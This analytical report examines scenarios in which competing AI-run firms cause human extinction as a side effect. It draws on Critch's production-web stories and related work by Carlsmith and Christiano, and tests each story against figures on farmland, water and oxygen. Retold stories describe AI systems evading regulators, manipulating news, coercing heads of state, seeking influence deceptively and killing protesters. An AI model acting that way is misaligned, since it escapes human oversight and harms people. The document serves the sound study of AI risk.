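# Human Extinction as a Side Effect of Many Competing AI-Run Firms

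## What the scenario claims and the terms it uses

Human extinction as a side effect of many competing AI-run firms is a scenario that some researchers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) take seriously and others doubt. An AI-run firm is a company, whoever owns it, in which AI systems and robots make almost all the decisions and do almost all the work. In the scenario, such firms come to make up most of the world's industry. They mine, smelt, build, generate power and sell to one another. None of them is hostile to people, but together they use up or poison things that people need to live but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, until nobody can live on Earth.

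The best-known version comes from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person, company or machine causing it. The stories centre on what he named the "production web", a network of automated firms that supply one another and need nothing from people. *TASRA* (2023), which Critch wrote with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, retells the story in a catalogue of society-wide dangers from AI.

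Critch illustrates how a disaster can have no single cause by describing a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the others carry on and the straggler hurries to catch up. The group also still arrives if someone else takes the lead. Critch thinks competitive pressure to produce works the same way, because if one firm shuts down or slows down, another takes over its role. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one whose outcome depends little on who carries out which step. One remedy would be to give every AI system a strong preference against human extinction, and another would be to weaken the competitive pressure and build better ways for firms to cooperate. Critch thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary, and much of the dispute over his scenario concerns whether well-behaved AI systems would be enough on their own.

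### The terms

In a multipolar world, several AI systems, firms or states hold comparable power. An example would be an economy of several hundred AI-run mining, steel and power companies, none of them able to dictate to the rest. In a unipolar world, a single AI system, or a group that acts as a unit, holds decisive power. An example would be a world where one AI system controlled every army and power grid and nobody could overrule it.

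A takeover is a deliberate seizure of control from humans by one AI system or a coordinated group of them. For example, an AI system carries out a takeover if it copies itself onto outside computers, locks out its operators and occupies the power stations so that nobody can switch it off. Some writers use the word more loosely. Clarke and Martin (2021), in *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios*, apply it to any future in which AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions. On that definition, a world of AI-run firms with bad enough goals counts as a takeover even if no firm seizes anything. People can therefore disagree about whether the scenario is a takeover while agreeing about everything that happens in it.

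Whether a world is multipolar and whether it suffers a takeover are separate questions. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) argues for worrying about takeover, in which AI systems gain and hold power in ways their designers did not intend, until people have permanently lost control. This does not require one system to dominate the world, since the power-seeking of many can add up. Conversely, a single dominant AI could ruin the air as a by-product of its projects without any interest in the people breathing it. The scenario here combines many competing systems with no takeover.

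Critch and Russell give an algal bloom as an example of a side effect. Algae take in sunlight and material from the sea, multiply, and sometimes produce toxins that harm other sea life and human swimmers, though nothing in the process is directed at the swimmers. Side-effect extinction is likewise the death of all humans through actions that were not aimed at killing them.

A side effect is an outcome that no one aims at, though people may foresee it. A factory owner who knows his factory is killing the river downstream, and keeps running it because it makes money, is still producing a side effect. Critch and Russell classify cases like his separately, as "willful indifference". They reserve "diffusion of responsibility" for harm where no one group is primarily accountable for the technology behind it, and they put the production web in that category. A world of AI-run firms would probably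 contain a good deal of both.

Alignment is how far an AI system does what the people it works for want. Carlsmith distinguishes a system with the wrong objectives from one that makes mistakes. If a trading program buys a stock that then falls, the failure is one of competence, because the program's objective was still to make money. A system that runs the electricity grid for two towns is misaligned if a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one of them in certain storms. Alignment is also a matter of degree. A system that makes a million decisions a day and departs from its owner's wishes in one out of ten thousand does so a hundred times a day.

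The definition refers to the people a system works for, not humanity as a whole. Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, argues that AI systems could obey their users faithfully and humanity could still die out, because some of those users would not much care whether it did. Critch and Russell add a case that does not require callous owners, in which many systems, each pursuing its own purpose, undo one another's efforts as in a prisoner's dilemma (where each party does better by defecting but all do worse when everyone defects). Carlsmith disagrees with Critch about where the emphasis belongs, though he does not argue the point against him. He writes that he would feel substantially better about the whole situation if researchers could reliably align one system with its designers.

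### Seven links

The scenario sounds like a single claim, but it contains at least seven, and each takes the earlier ones for granted.

1. AI-run industry can run without people. Mines, power stations, factories, builders and freight companies form a closed loop, a set of industries that can maintain and expand itself without human workers or customers. If even one essential step still needs people, the firms have a reason to keep people alive.
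2. That industry damages something people must have and machines can do without. The damage has to be severe enough, and widespread enough, that people cannot get round it with greenhouses, water treatment or sealed buildings.
3. No firm has a reason of its own to stop. The gains from production go to the firm, and the harm falls on people it needs neither as staff nor as buyers.
4. Firms that hold back lose ground. A firm that spends part of its income on protecting people grows more slowly than one that does not, and over time the careless firms hold most of the economy.
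5. The AI systems do not agree among themselves to protect people. A binding agreement that covered every firm would remove the disadvantage in link 4, so the scenario needs such an agreement to be missing or to break down.
6. People notice or act too late. By the time the harm is plain, the industry is too large, too well defended or too necessary to daily life for anyone to switch it off.
7. Owners, aligned AI systems and governments fail to prevent it. Owners could give different orders, AI systems that work for people could warn them or help them, and governments could pass laws and enforce them. All of this has to fall short.

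Link 4 on its own is ordinary market economics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that competition without coercion has been a major force for human progress because it lowers the cost of goods. It also warns that selection can favour the least conscientious, as when countries with environmental protections fall behind countries without them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a chief executive who insists on human approval for big automated decisions, so her company takes hours to close deals while her rivals take minutes. This competition harms people only if links 2 and 3 also hold, meaning that faster production destroys something people need and the producers do not bear the loss.

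Critch and Russell summarise their scenario in four steps. AI spreads while it is useful; competition leads institutions to hand control to it and to prefer dealing with other automated firms; people cannot agree when to slow down or stop; and once these firms form a closed loop, they have no incentive to protect human well-being and eventually become harmful. These steps touch on most of the seven links, but the last step is the least developed. The summary does not explain what the firms would destroy or how completely (link 2), or mention whether AI systems might negotiate a way out on people's behalf (link 5), so a reader could accept all four steps and still doubt that anybody would die.

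For extinction to follow, every link must hold. The probability of the whole is a product, with each link judged on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

P(extinction by this route) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × … × P(7, given 1 to 6)

Someone who gives each of the seven links an 80% chance gets about 21% for the whole scenario. At 90% each, the result is about 48%. If six links get 90% and one gets 10%, the result is about 5%, so a single unlikely link is enough to make the whole scenario unlikely. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates. Carlsmith used the same method on his six-premise argument about power-seeking AI and reached roughly 5% for a catastrophe by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% a year later. His premises are different, so his numbers do not apply here.

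The method can mislead in two ways. First, judging each link in isolation usually gives too low an estimate. If AI-run industry has already stripped most of the farmland and no firm has stopped, governments are evidently not working well, so link 7 is far more probable than it looks from today. Second, a vivid story can be mistaken for one that has been argued all the way through. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step of a pathway to catastrophe needs its own argument, and that evidence for one step does not support the rest. It also points out that blocking an essential step lowers the risk of that pathway only. Other pathways may remain open, and several may share a weakness.

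### Extinction, collapse and survival without influence

This report uses Sienicki and Sienicki's definitions of three outcomes that writers on AI often fail to distinguish. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Collapse of civilisation means a large and lasting loss of the organisations, technology, production and institutions that sustain global society. It becomes irreversible if the survivors can never restore enough of them. Permanent disempowerment means that people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have lost meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it.

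None of the three implies another. A disaster that killed billions would not cause extinction if a few thousand people survived in sealed shelters with their own air and crops. Even a population too small or too unhealthy to have children is not yet extinct, and predicting its extinction requires further assumptions about biology and medicine. People are scattered across the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so anyone who predicts extinction needs to explain how the last survivors die as well as the first victims.

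In many other disasters, such as a war or a financial crash, the damage tends to stop when the institutions behind it fail. A closed loop of AI-run industry would not depend on human cities, so it would keep running after they failed and could go on changing the air and water around even the most remote survivors. This argument relies on link 1 and is no stronger than that link.

Disempowerment could happen without physical damage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes people voluntarily handing influence to more competent AI systems through many small decisions that together erode their control. Other writers call this gradual disempowerment. It might be an early stage of the extinction scenario, since people who have lost influence can no longer protect the air, or it might be the lasting outcome. If AI-run firms ignored every vote and law but left farmland intact, people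 would be disempowered but could still feed themselves. Carlsmith treats disempowerment as one premise and the claim that it would be an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) as another.

The production web story leaves its ending open. In Critch and Russell's version, people eventually have to choose when and how to stop the firms by physical means. At best they shut the firms down and avoid extinction, but live through decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine. At worst they end up in a military conflict with the firms, or perish before they can organise a defence.

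### War and deliberate killing

Critch's 2021 post also describes a different scenario, the "flash war". Two countries each build AI systems to monitor the other's weapons and retaliate with full force at the first sign of attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. Critch presents this alongside the production web because in both cases the harm results from the structure of the situation and nobody wants it. But in a flash war, weapons working as intended kill people, even if a mistake set them off, while in side-effect extinction people die because the fields and air no longer support them. Critch and Russell likewise give criminal and military uses of AI categories of their own. The safeguards also differ, since better attack detection would not protect topsoil.

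The line between a side effect and deliberate killing is not always clear. If people attack the firms' installations and the defences kill them, those deaths are not quite a side effect. Human motives also blur the line. Critch (2024) expects that between 1% and 10% of people would knowingly tolerate an economy that is squeezing humanity out, some because they are short-sighted or care only about their own goals, and others because they think humanity deserves to die out. The scenario includes an executive who ignores the harm, but not someone who builds the same industry to get rid of people, since that is slow but deliberate killing.

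In the same essay, Critch put the chance that humanity loses control of one of the first highly capable AI systems and dies out at about 35%. He put the additional chance that it dies out later by gradually ceding the Earth to AI, which he calls "industrial dehumanization", at about 50%. Both figures are his personal judgement, not results from a model. The 50% covers more than side-effect extinction, because he lists armed conflict among the possible causes of death, along with pollution and resource depletion.

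A commenter on the essay questioned whether industrial dehumanization would be the cause of human extinction. The commenter suspected that technology advanced enough to run the world's industry without people would also make it easy to kill everyone quickly, by intent or by accident, and that this would happen first. The objection is compatible with all seven links in the chain.

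## The production web and other published scenarios

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells the production web story in four versions, numbered 1a to 1d. The versions differ in which jobs machines take over first, how banks and governments respond, and how fast everything happens. All four end in human extinction.

### From office software to a closed economy

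Version 1a begins with an algorithm that combines language processing and planning. Competing software companies use it to build management assistants, which read a firm's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them and settle some disputes. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at several levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions start to fall behind.

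The automated firms then begin to trade mainly with one another, because they answer faster and can negotiate more deals at once. They include firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, as well as "precision manufacturing" companies, whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. One firm develops an engineer-assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

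In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie retell the story and explain how the trading step could happen. An automated steelmaker asks hundreds of suppliers for a quote on iron ore. Suppliers with automated sales systems reply in seconds, while those with human sales teams take hours. Delay costs money, so within months the steelmaker buys only from the automated suppliers, although nobody at the company decided to shut people out. The firms in this version trade at machine speed but still need people, because robots can't yet do all the physical work. Management software hires workers through gig platforms and sends instructions to their phones ("Move 47 boxes from warehouse section A3 to loading dock 7"). If those workers stayed at home, the firms would stop. Critch gets from fast trading to a closed loop by supposing that robots can replace these workers.

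Next, regulators lose track of the firms, which switch to purely digital currencies to avoid waiting for human-run banks and so leave auditors no paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. Courts in the story rely on the consumer welfare standard, a test in competition law based mainly on whether a firm's conduct harms its customers, for example through higher prices. Because these firms sell good products at very low prices, it is hard to make a case against them.

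People eventually become certain that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival. By then the facilities are too widespread, too well defended and too necessary for everyday life for anyone to stop them. The firms no longer have to appease people, and less and less of what they do benefits humans. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen are gradually depleted until nobody can survive.

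Critch gives that last stage a single sentence. He names no industrial process that would use up the oxygen and gives no quantities or dates. He also doesn't explain why, at an earlier stage, the firms would fortify themselves or against whom, when a steelworks normally has a fence and some guards. People are presumably paying the firms something while the firms supply their basic needs, and he doesn't explain why that payment stops being worth having. Grey and Segerie end their retelling before any physical damage occurs, with an economy that people cannot shut down without immediate collapse. They say the economy could then fail suddenly or slowly.

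### Engineers first, banks that keep up, and a two-year version

Version 1b reverses the order of automation. The first product is a coding assistant, so engineers lose their jobs before managers do. Firms still have to strike deals, and some use the coding assistant to build negotiating software. Later, a firm in the web develops a manager-assistant that decides what to build next and passes instructions to the coding software. The rest of the story is the same as in the earlier version.

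Version 1c gives human institutions a better start. Some banks automate and keep pace with the firms. Governments demand regular, detailed reports on what the firms spend, how the spending serves their business objectives and how those objectives benefit society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract production web companies, and output, exports and living standards in those countries boom. Stricter countries loosen their rules too or decline in importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find no way to do it without civil war against the firms and the people who depend on them.

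The regulators in 1c can see at least part of what is happening, but any country would lose too much by acting alone. Grey and Segerie suggest that governments would court such firms because the firms bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals. A firm that dislikes a new law can threaten to move. It can also turn itself into a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which operates through software and has no home country.

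Version 1d involves DAOs from the start and covers around two years. A fictional company called CoinMart invents a currency, GasCoin, and gives away bargaining software to encourage people to use it. Developers build DAOs that look for profitable partnerships between companies, arrange them by email and keep a share of the proceeds. There are five of these DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they have business arrangements with almost every major company. In the second half of the first year, one rich DAO builds free solar-powered homes, eventually 100,000 a day, and robot-run farms that provide free food. The DAO gives cars and yachts to homeowners who might object.

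Early in the second year, three DAOs start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day until its resources run out. If none shut down, one factory would become about 60 million within ten days. In Critch's story these events take months, so something must slow the growth a great deal, but the only limit he mentions is that each factory runs out of resources. He takes no position on how fast such an economy could develop.

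Version 1d fits the idea of a disaster without a takeover least well. Its DAOs run anonymous news sites that leak true information to shift companies' bargaining positions, and they select the news people read to make DAOs look good. When one DAO brokers a deal to abolish nuclear weapons, armed drones visit some heads of state to encourage them to sign. Disarming governments by threat comes close to a deliberate seizure of control, even if the DAOs want it only for the sake of production. AI systems also cooperate successfully in this version. The three factory-building DAOs avoid a war by dividing the Earth and the space above it into three sectors, but the agreement does nothing for the people living there.

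### The control loop

Critch offers all four versions as examples of a robust agent-agnostic process. He thinks such a process stays on course because of a control loop, which is feedback that corrects departures from that course. In a simple control loop, a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets too cold, which brings the temperature back to its setting.

In the production web, firms that slow down are corrected by losing business. A firm that brings back human approval loses deals to faster rivals and shrinks until it hardly affects how automated the economy is. The same correction applies to banks. Firms stop using banks that stay slow, as in version 1a, and keep using banks that automate, as in version 1c. Money moves at machine speed in both cases, so someone who understood this feedback loop could predict that people would lose control of payments without knowing whether the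 banks would automate.

Critch compares looking at individual actors and looking at the process to studying the human body through chemistry and through biology. Both can be right, and they suggest different treatments. In his example of friends walking to a restaurant, persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere is sometimes easier than persuading one person to leave the group. Similarly, he thinks changing the rules of competition might be easier than correcting firms one at a time. He admits that nobody has yet worked out what level of competitive pressure would be tolerable in any given industry. He does not regard all such processes as harmful, and he endorses a proposal by Clark and Hadfield for regulators to compete in a market, which he sees as an attempt to start a self-sustaining process that protects people.

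The four versions of the production web story do not show that the process is robust all the way to extinction. Critch varied who gets automated first, what banks do and how fast it all happens, but he gave every version the same last sentence about farmland, water and oxygen, so they all end the same way because he wrote them that way. A harder test would change the steps closest to the deaths and see whether competition still led to extinction. For example, one large country could ban the conversion of farmland and enforce the ban, or people could keep enough income to go on buying food.

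A reviewer of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* considered it one of the most important posts on AI risk, but objected that almost every version of the scenario assumes a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. Real companies, especially big ones, can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against firms whose behaviour they dislike. The reviewer expected that more detailed scenarios could answer most of these objections. The objections still matter, because the control loop is only as strong as the penalty for inefficiency. If slow firms survive for decades, people have that long to change the rules.

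### Industries that serve machines and industries that serve people

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch sorts industries into two groups. The "machine economy" includes the industries needed, at some scale, to create and maintain machines: mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The "human economy" includes those that serve people and not machines: health care, agriculture, education, entertainment and environmental stewardship.

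The first group can in principle keep itself going. Mines supply ore, and materials firms turn it into steel, copper and glass. Manufacturers use these to make robots, trucks, solar panels and replacement parts for the mines. Builders put up factories on land from real estate firms, utilities power them, and freight companies carry goods between them. None of this requires hospitals or farms. Critch says these industries are the minimal set needed to remove people from the economy as both producers and consumers.

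The list makes the loop look simpler than it would be. "Manufacturing" has to cover everything from bolts to the computer chips that run the robots, and making any one of these could still require people. Critch also places environmental stewardship in the human economy. He does not spell out that the industry that cleans up air and water would therefore shrink along with farming and medicine, just as the industries that pollute them grew. His remedy is to keep the human-serving industries large and profitable, so that powerful businesses have a stake in keeping people alive. Critch has co-founded a health-care company, so he has a commercial interest in that remedy.

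A closed loop can stay small. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of the number of humanlike robots in the world. It distinguishes the point at which robots can sustain their numbers by their own production from the point at which they outnumber people. Well below the first point, robots exist only because human-organised industry keeps making them. Above it, their numbers can still level off if growth creates obstacles to further growth, and whether they ever match the human population depends on how high that level is. By the same reasoning, an automated economy like the production web might maintain itself indefinitely while using a small part of the Earth's land and water. For people to die out, the loop must close and then keep expanding for a long time.

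### Robots with votes

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, by Critch and the University of Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman (2025), includes a story with a more definite ending. The paper sorts possible disasters by whether anyone intended to kill, and this story is its example of one in which nobody did.

The timeline starts in 2026, when language models routinely handle business correspondence in many sectors. From 2027 humanlike robots become common as assistants, and in big cities they make up perhaps 2% of the humanlike figures on the street. They are patient, attractive and good at conversation, and many people regard them as friends. By 2028 or 2029 people widely debate whether robots are sentient. Many of the robots argue fervently that they are, because people have trained or asked them to. More and more jurisdictions grant certain robots the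 same legal rights as humans.

At the same time, AI systems begin advising human politicians, who all but promise to approve whatever the systems recommend. Measurable parts of the economy improve, and people in many regions benefit. Some countries later let AI systems stand for office, and some ban the ownership of sufficiently intelligent robots as a form of slavery. In 2030 fleets of unionised robots enter the workforce as legal persons. They pledge to give their earnings to charity and to pay small dividends to the people who created and supported them. Robots soon become the world's main producers and consumers, and humans become a minority of voters.

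Then, in one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines becomes more profitable than growing food. Food supplies shrink, and pollution that harms people but not machines increases in some places. People protest without effect. Some turn to violence, and the machines kill them as pests. Within a few years after farming ends worldwide, most of the remaining humans have died, mainly of starvation.

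In the 2021 story, the firms escape the law because officials can't follow what they do. In the 2025 story, legislatures and courts openly give the robots their position, for reasons that many people find morally compelling. The later story is also clearer about how people die, since one industry outbids another for land. It also changes who owns the economy, because a robot with full legal rights need not have an owner, whereas version 1a of the 2021 story still has human board members, though they are overwhelmed.

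The 2025 story leaves different steps unexplained. If farmland becomes scarce, food prices should rise until farming pays again, unless people have almost nothing to spend. The ending therefore depends on human income collapsing, yet Critch and Tsimerman describe robots that donate their earnings to charity. They don't say why none of this money buys food for starving people. They also don't explain why robots built to be good friends to people would vote as a bloc against humans, or why the few humans who still own robots couldn't afford to eat.

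The 2025 story also requires the number of robots to grow very fast. If robots are 2% of the humanlike figures in a city, there is one robot for every 49 people. To match the human population three years later, their number would have to double roughly every six months, even if every village already had as many robots per person as a big city. The model in *When will androids outnumber humans?* treats a self-sustaining robot industry and a robot majority as two separate transitions. In the 2025 story, both happen within a few years and nothing slows the second.

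Critch and Tsimerman count a disaster as intentional if someone set out to kill even a few people and almost everyone died as a result. Protesters are killed in this story, but they can still call it unintentional because most people die of starvation, which nobody planned. They define "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans, so a story in which "most" of the remaining people die may meet the definition and still leave survivors.

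### Earlier versions of the idea

Several of these ideas are older than Critch's post. In the essay *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) describes multipolar traps, in which competition for one thing rewards whoever gives up something else that people value. Once one competitor does this, the others have to follow, and all of them end up in the same relative position but worse off. Examples include arms races and countries cutting taxes to attract business, which resembles governments loosening their rules in version 1c. Alexander thinks humanity's best hope is a "Gardener", an entity that optimises for human values. A reply on the blog Nintil argues that he is too pessimistic, that he seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that the outlook improves if they are only 95% selfish.

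Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), also by Alexander, is closer to the production web. He imagines an electric-car battery company that replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with algorithms and robots. An automated investment fund then buys it, and it comes to sell its batteries for trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies. He describes the simplest possible closed loop as one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, they could go on expanding whether or not anyone wanted steel or robots.

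Alexander doubts that such loops, which serve no human demand, would form except by accident. The first companies had to sell to people, the next had to sell to those companies, and so on, so all production should eventually serve people. Investment should work the same way, with people as the final shareholders. He allows that accidents happen, and cites two pricing algorithms that together pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. Small errors could also add up, so that after a hundred layers of companies supplying companies, the last is doing something no person wants.

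The production web could lead to the same accident in a more ordinary way, because firms can end up in a closed trading loop just by choosing the fastest suppliers. It is weaker on Alexander's second point, since people still own shares in version 1a and Critch does not explain why the owners' income stops buying them food. Alexander did not expect such an economy to develop. He thought a superintelligent AI would probably emerge from a laboratory first.

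Paul Christiano, who once led a language model alignment team at OpenAI, described two kinds of failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first, AI systems become very good at improving whatever people can measure. Companies pursue profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. Some countries try to slow down but fall behind economically and militarily. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence for themselves. They behave well while that helps them gain influence, until a shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, sets off so many failures at once that people can't recover.

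Christiano calls the first failure "going out with a whimper". He pictures humanity spreading through the stars with its present values reduced to one weak force among many, which is permanent disempowerment, not extinction. The second failure involves a great deal of destruction and leaves influence-seeking systems that people probably can't remove. Machines don't use up the farmland or the air in either scenario. Christiano adds that any precise picture of a catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely.

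## Land, water and air that people need and machines do not

A few published figures are enough to estimate roughly how much industry it would take to use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen in Critch's stories. Industry would have to grow a great deal to displace the world's farms, but that much growth is not impossible. No process that firms run today could use up the oxygen.

The stories also assume that only humans need these resources. This is nearly true of oxygen, since a battery-powered digger would work just as well in nitrogen. But machines also need some of the others. Power stations need cooling water, factories need stable ground, and chip plants need very clean air. A firm that ruins a resource it needs bears part of the loss, which gives it some reason to be careful.

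Farmland is only partly useful to machines. They can use flat, sunny ground but not topsoil, so a firm could look after a site very well and still end its use for growing food.

### Farmland

In Critch and Tsimerman's 2025 story, solar panels push out crops because they pay better. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Land statistics 2001–2023. Global, regional and country trends* (2025) lists about 1,600 million hectares of cropland, 3,200 million of pasture, 4,050 million of forest and 4,150 million of other land, including deserts, glaciers, barren ground and built-up areas.

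Suppose solar panels covered all the cropland and produced an average of 10 watts per square metre, an assumed figure that allows for darkness, cloud and gaps between the rows.

1,600 million hectares = 16 trillion square metres

16 trillion square metres × 10 watts = 160 terawatts

160 terawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 1.4 million terawatt-hours (TWh) a year

World electricity demand was 31,779 TWh in 2025, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). Panels on all the cropland would therefore produce about 44 times that much, which is between five and six doublings. The result doesn't depend much on the exact yield, since industry would need one more doubling to fill the same land if the true yield were 20 watts, and one fewer if it were 5 watts.

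Today's industry is far smaller than that. Solar power produced 2,778 TWh in 2025, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). At 10 watts per square metre, generating that much takes about 3 million hectares, equal to 0.2% of the world's cropland. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* reports that data centres used 788 TWh, which solar panels could generate on less than a million hectares. Solar output would have to double about nine times before the panels covered an area equal to the world's cropland. Ember finds that it has been doubling roughly every three years, though nobody knows how long that can last.

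Panels also work in deserts, where they displace no crops. Farmland is usually flat, cleared and close to roads and power lines, but a firm with a choice might well build on cheap barren land first. If industry used all the desert, pasture, forest and glaciers before any farmland, that land would provide about 310 times today's electricity at the same yield, a little over eight doublings. Leaving farmland until last would therefore protect it for fewer than three extra doublings, so if growth continued, where firms built first would matter less than whether anything stopped them.

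A hectare earns far more under solar panels than under crops. FAO puts the gross value of farm output at almost $900 per hectare. That average seems to include pasture, but even if cropland produced all the world's farm output, the figure would be only about $2,700 per hectare of cropland. At 10 watts per square metre, a hectare of panels generates 876 megawatt-hours a year, which would sell for about $26,000 at an illustrative price of $30 per megawatt-hour.

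Both figures are sales, not profits, and panels cost much more to install than a field costs to sow. Panels haven't replaced the world's crops partly because nobody would buy that much electricity. With today's customers, 44 times today's supply would push the price towards zero. The scenario therefore depends on an industry that keeps finding uses for the power, as an expanding closed loop of AI-run firms might.

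People could in principle pay to keep their fields. FAO figures imply 0.19 hectares of cropland per person. If solar panels on that land could earn $26,000 per hectare per year, each person would have to pay up to $5,000 a year to match those sales, though the real figure would be lower because the panel owner has to cover the cost of the panels. Many people in rich countries could afford that much, but most people in poor countries couldn't.

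Human extinction would require far more than a famine. One ten-thousandth of today's cropland, 160,000 hectares, could feed about 840,000 people at the current average number of people fed per hectare. Industry would have to cover nearly every usable field, or something else would have to make the remaining fields unusable.

*Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk* argues that even losing the topsoil would not end farming. Farmers could keep growing crops on worn-out soil indefinitely with fertiliser, irrigation and calcium carbonate to reduce acidity, and half of the world's soil should last a thousand years or more. This is a good answer to erosion, but not to factories being built on farmland. The argument also assumes that somebody still makes fertiliser and pumps water for human farmers. In an economy of AI-run firms that sell mostly to one another, people might have to do this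 themselves, which would be feasible for a small community but much harder for billions.

### Fresh water

Farming uses 72% of the world's fresh water, according to an FAO report summarised in Down To Earth's *Expanding agricultural area no longer viable*. Industry and households use the other 28%. If total use stayed the same, non-farm use would have to grow to about 3.6 times its current level to take all of farming's share. That is less than two doublings, so water looks much easier to exhaust than land.

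The supply of fresh water is not fixed, however. Water that evaporates from a cooling tower returns as rain, though perhaps somewhere else. People can also desalinate seawater, which takes a modern plant roughly 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity per cubic metre. A person who drinks three litres a day needs about one cubic metre a year, so drinking water for eight billion people would take around 35 TWh a year, or 0.1% of the world's electricity. People with a little power, some equipment and access to the sea or another source would not run out of drinking water.

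Growing a person's food takes very roughly a thousand times as much water as the person drinks, most of it rain. Replacing all of that water with desalinated seawater would use about as much electricity as the world uses now. An industry 44 times today's size could easily spare the electricity, but nothing in the production web gives its firms a reason to. If industry caused a fatal water shortage, it would most likely do so by leaving too little water for crops. Critch's "drinking water" would matter mainly if something poisoned it.

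Machines need water too, but they can use water that people can't drink. Many power stations use seawater for cooling, and others use air, which makes them somewhat less efficient. Chip plants need extremely pure water to wash silicon, but they purify it on site, so a dirtier river raises their purification costs. The same river could kill people in a village without a treatment plant. Firms might therefore care whether a river keeps flowing but care little about how polluted it is.

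### Oxygen

*Impacts of Changes in Atmospheric O2 on Human Physiology* (Keeling, Powell and colleagues, 2021) puts the oxygen in the air at 37,125 petamoles, which works out to about 1.2 million gigatonnes (Gt, or billion tonnes). Burning fossil fuel uses about 38 Gt a year.

1,200,000 Gt ÷ 38 Gt a year ≈ 31,000 years

The measured decline is even slower. Scripps O2 Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that air lost 0.0019% of its oxygen per year between 1992 and 2009. At that rate, the oxygen would run out in about 50,000 years. Burning fuel alone would cause a larger loss, but plants worldwide have been growing more than they decay, which offsets part of it.

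Fossil fuel would run out long before oxygen did. Keeling and colleagues take 5,000 Gt of carbon as an estimate of all the fossil fuel that people might ever extract. Burning it would use 580 petamoles of oxygen, or 1.6% of the supply. The pressure of oxygen at sea level would fall from 159 to about 156.5 millimetres of mercury, roughly the same drop as moving 140 metres uphill. A larger or faster industry would burn this fuel sooner, but burning it would use no more oxygen.

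Cutting down the forests would not change the amount of oxygen in the air much. Plants release oxygen as they grow, and decay uses up nearly all of it. If photosynthesis stopped everywhere and all the organic matter in vegetation, soil and permafrost decayed, this would consume 435 petamoles of oxygen, or 1.2% of the amount in the air. People would starve, though there would still be enough oxygen to breathe.

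All the fuel and all the living and dead plant matter could together take up less than 3% of the oxygen in the air. People can live with much less oxygen than would remain. At 4,000 metres above sea level, the pressure of oxygen is about 97 millimetres of mercury, and some populations have lived at around that height for thousands of years. Lowering the oxygen at sea level to that pressure would mean removing about 14,000 petamoles, 14 times as much as the fuel, plants and soils could take up.

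Only the rocks hold enough material to react with so much oxygen. Shale and other sediments contain a great deal of carbon, but it is thinly spread. Industry would have to dig up and oxidise about 160,000 Gt of it, more than 30 times the estimate for fossil fuel. Keeling and colleagues note that very little of this carbon has any economic value. The carbon dioxide (CO2) produced would also kill people before the loss of oxygen did. Kharecha and Hansen (2008) equate 2.12 Gt of carbon with one part per million (ppm) of CO2 in the air, so 160,000 Gt would raise CO2 to about 7.5% of the air if it all stayed there.

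Metals wouldn't use up the oxygen either. Iron ore is already a kind of rust. Smelting removes its oxygen, and steel takes roughly the same amount back when it rusts, so even a huge number of rusting robots would change the air very little. Some industries buy pure oxygen separated from air, but sales were only about 0.4 Gt in 2018, one hundredth of what burning fuel uses.

In theory, nitrogen, oxygen and water could react to form nitric acid until all the oxygen was used up. *On detecting biospheres from chemical thermodynamic disequilibrium in planetary atmospheres* (2015) calculates that if the air and the sea reacted until nothing further changed, the ocean would reach a pH of 1.7, about as acidic as stomach acid. In 1923, the chemists Lewis and Randall wrote that they hoped no catalyst for this reaction would ever arise in nature.

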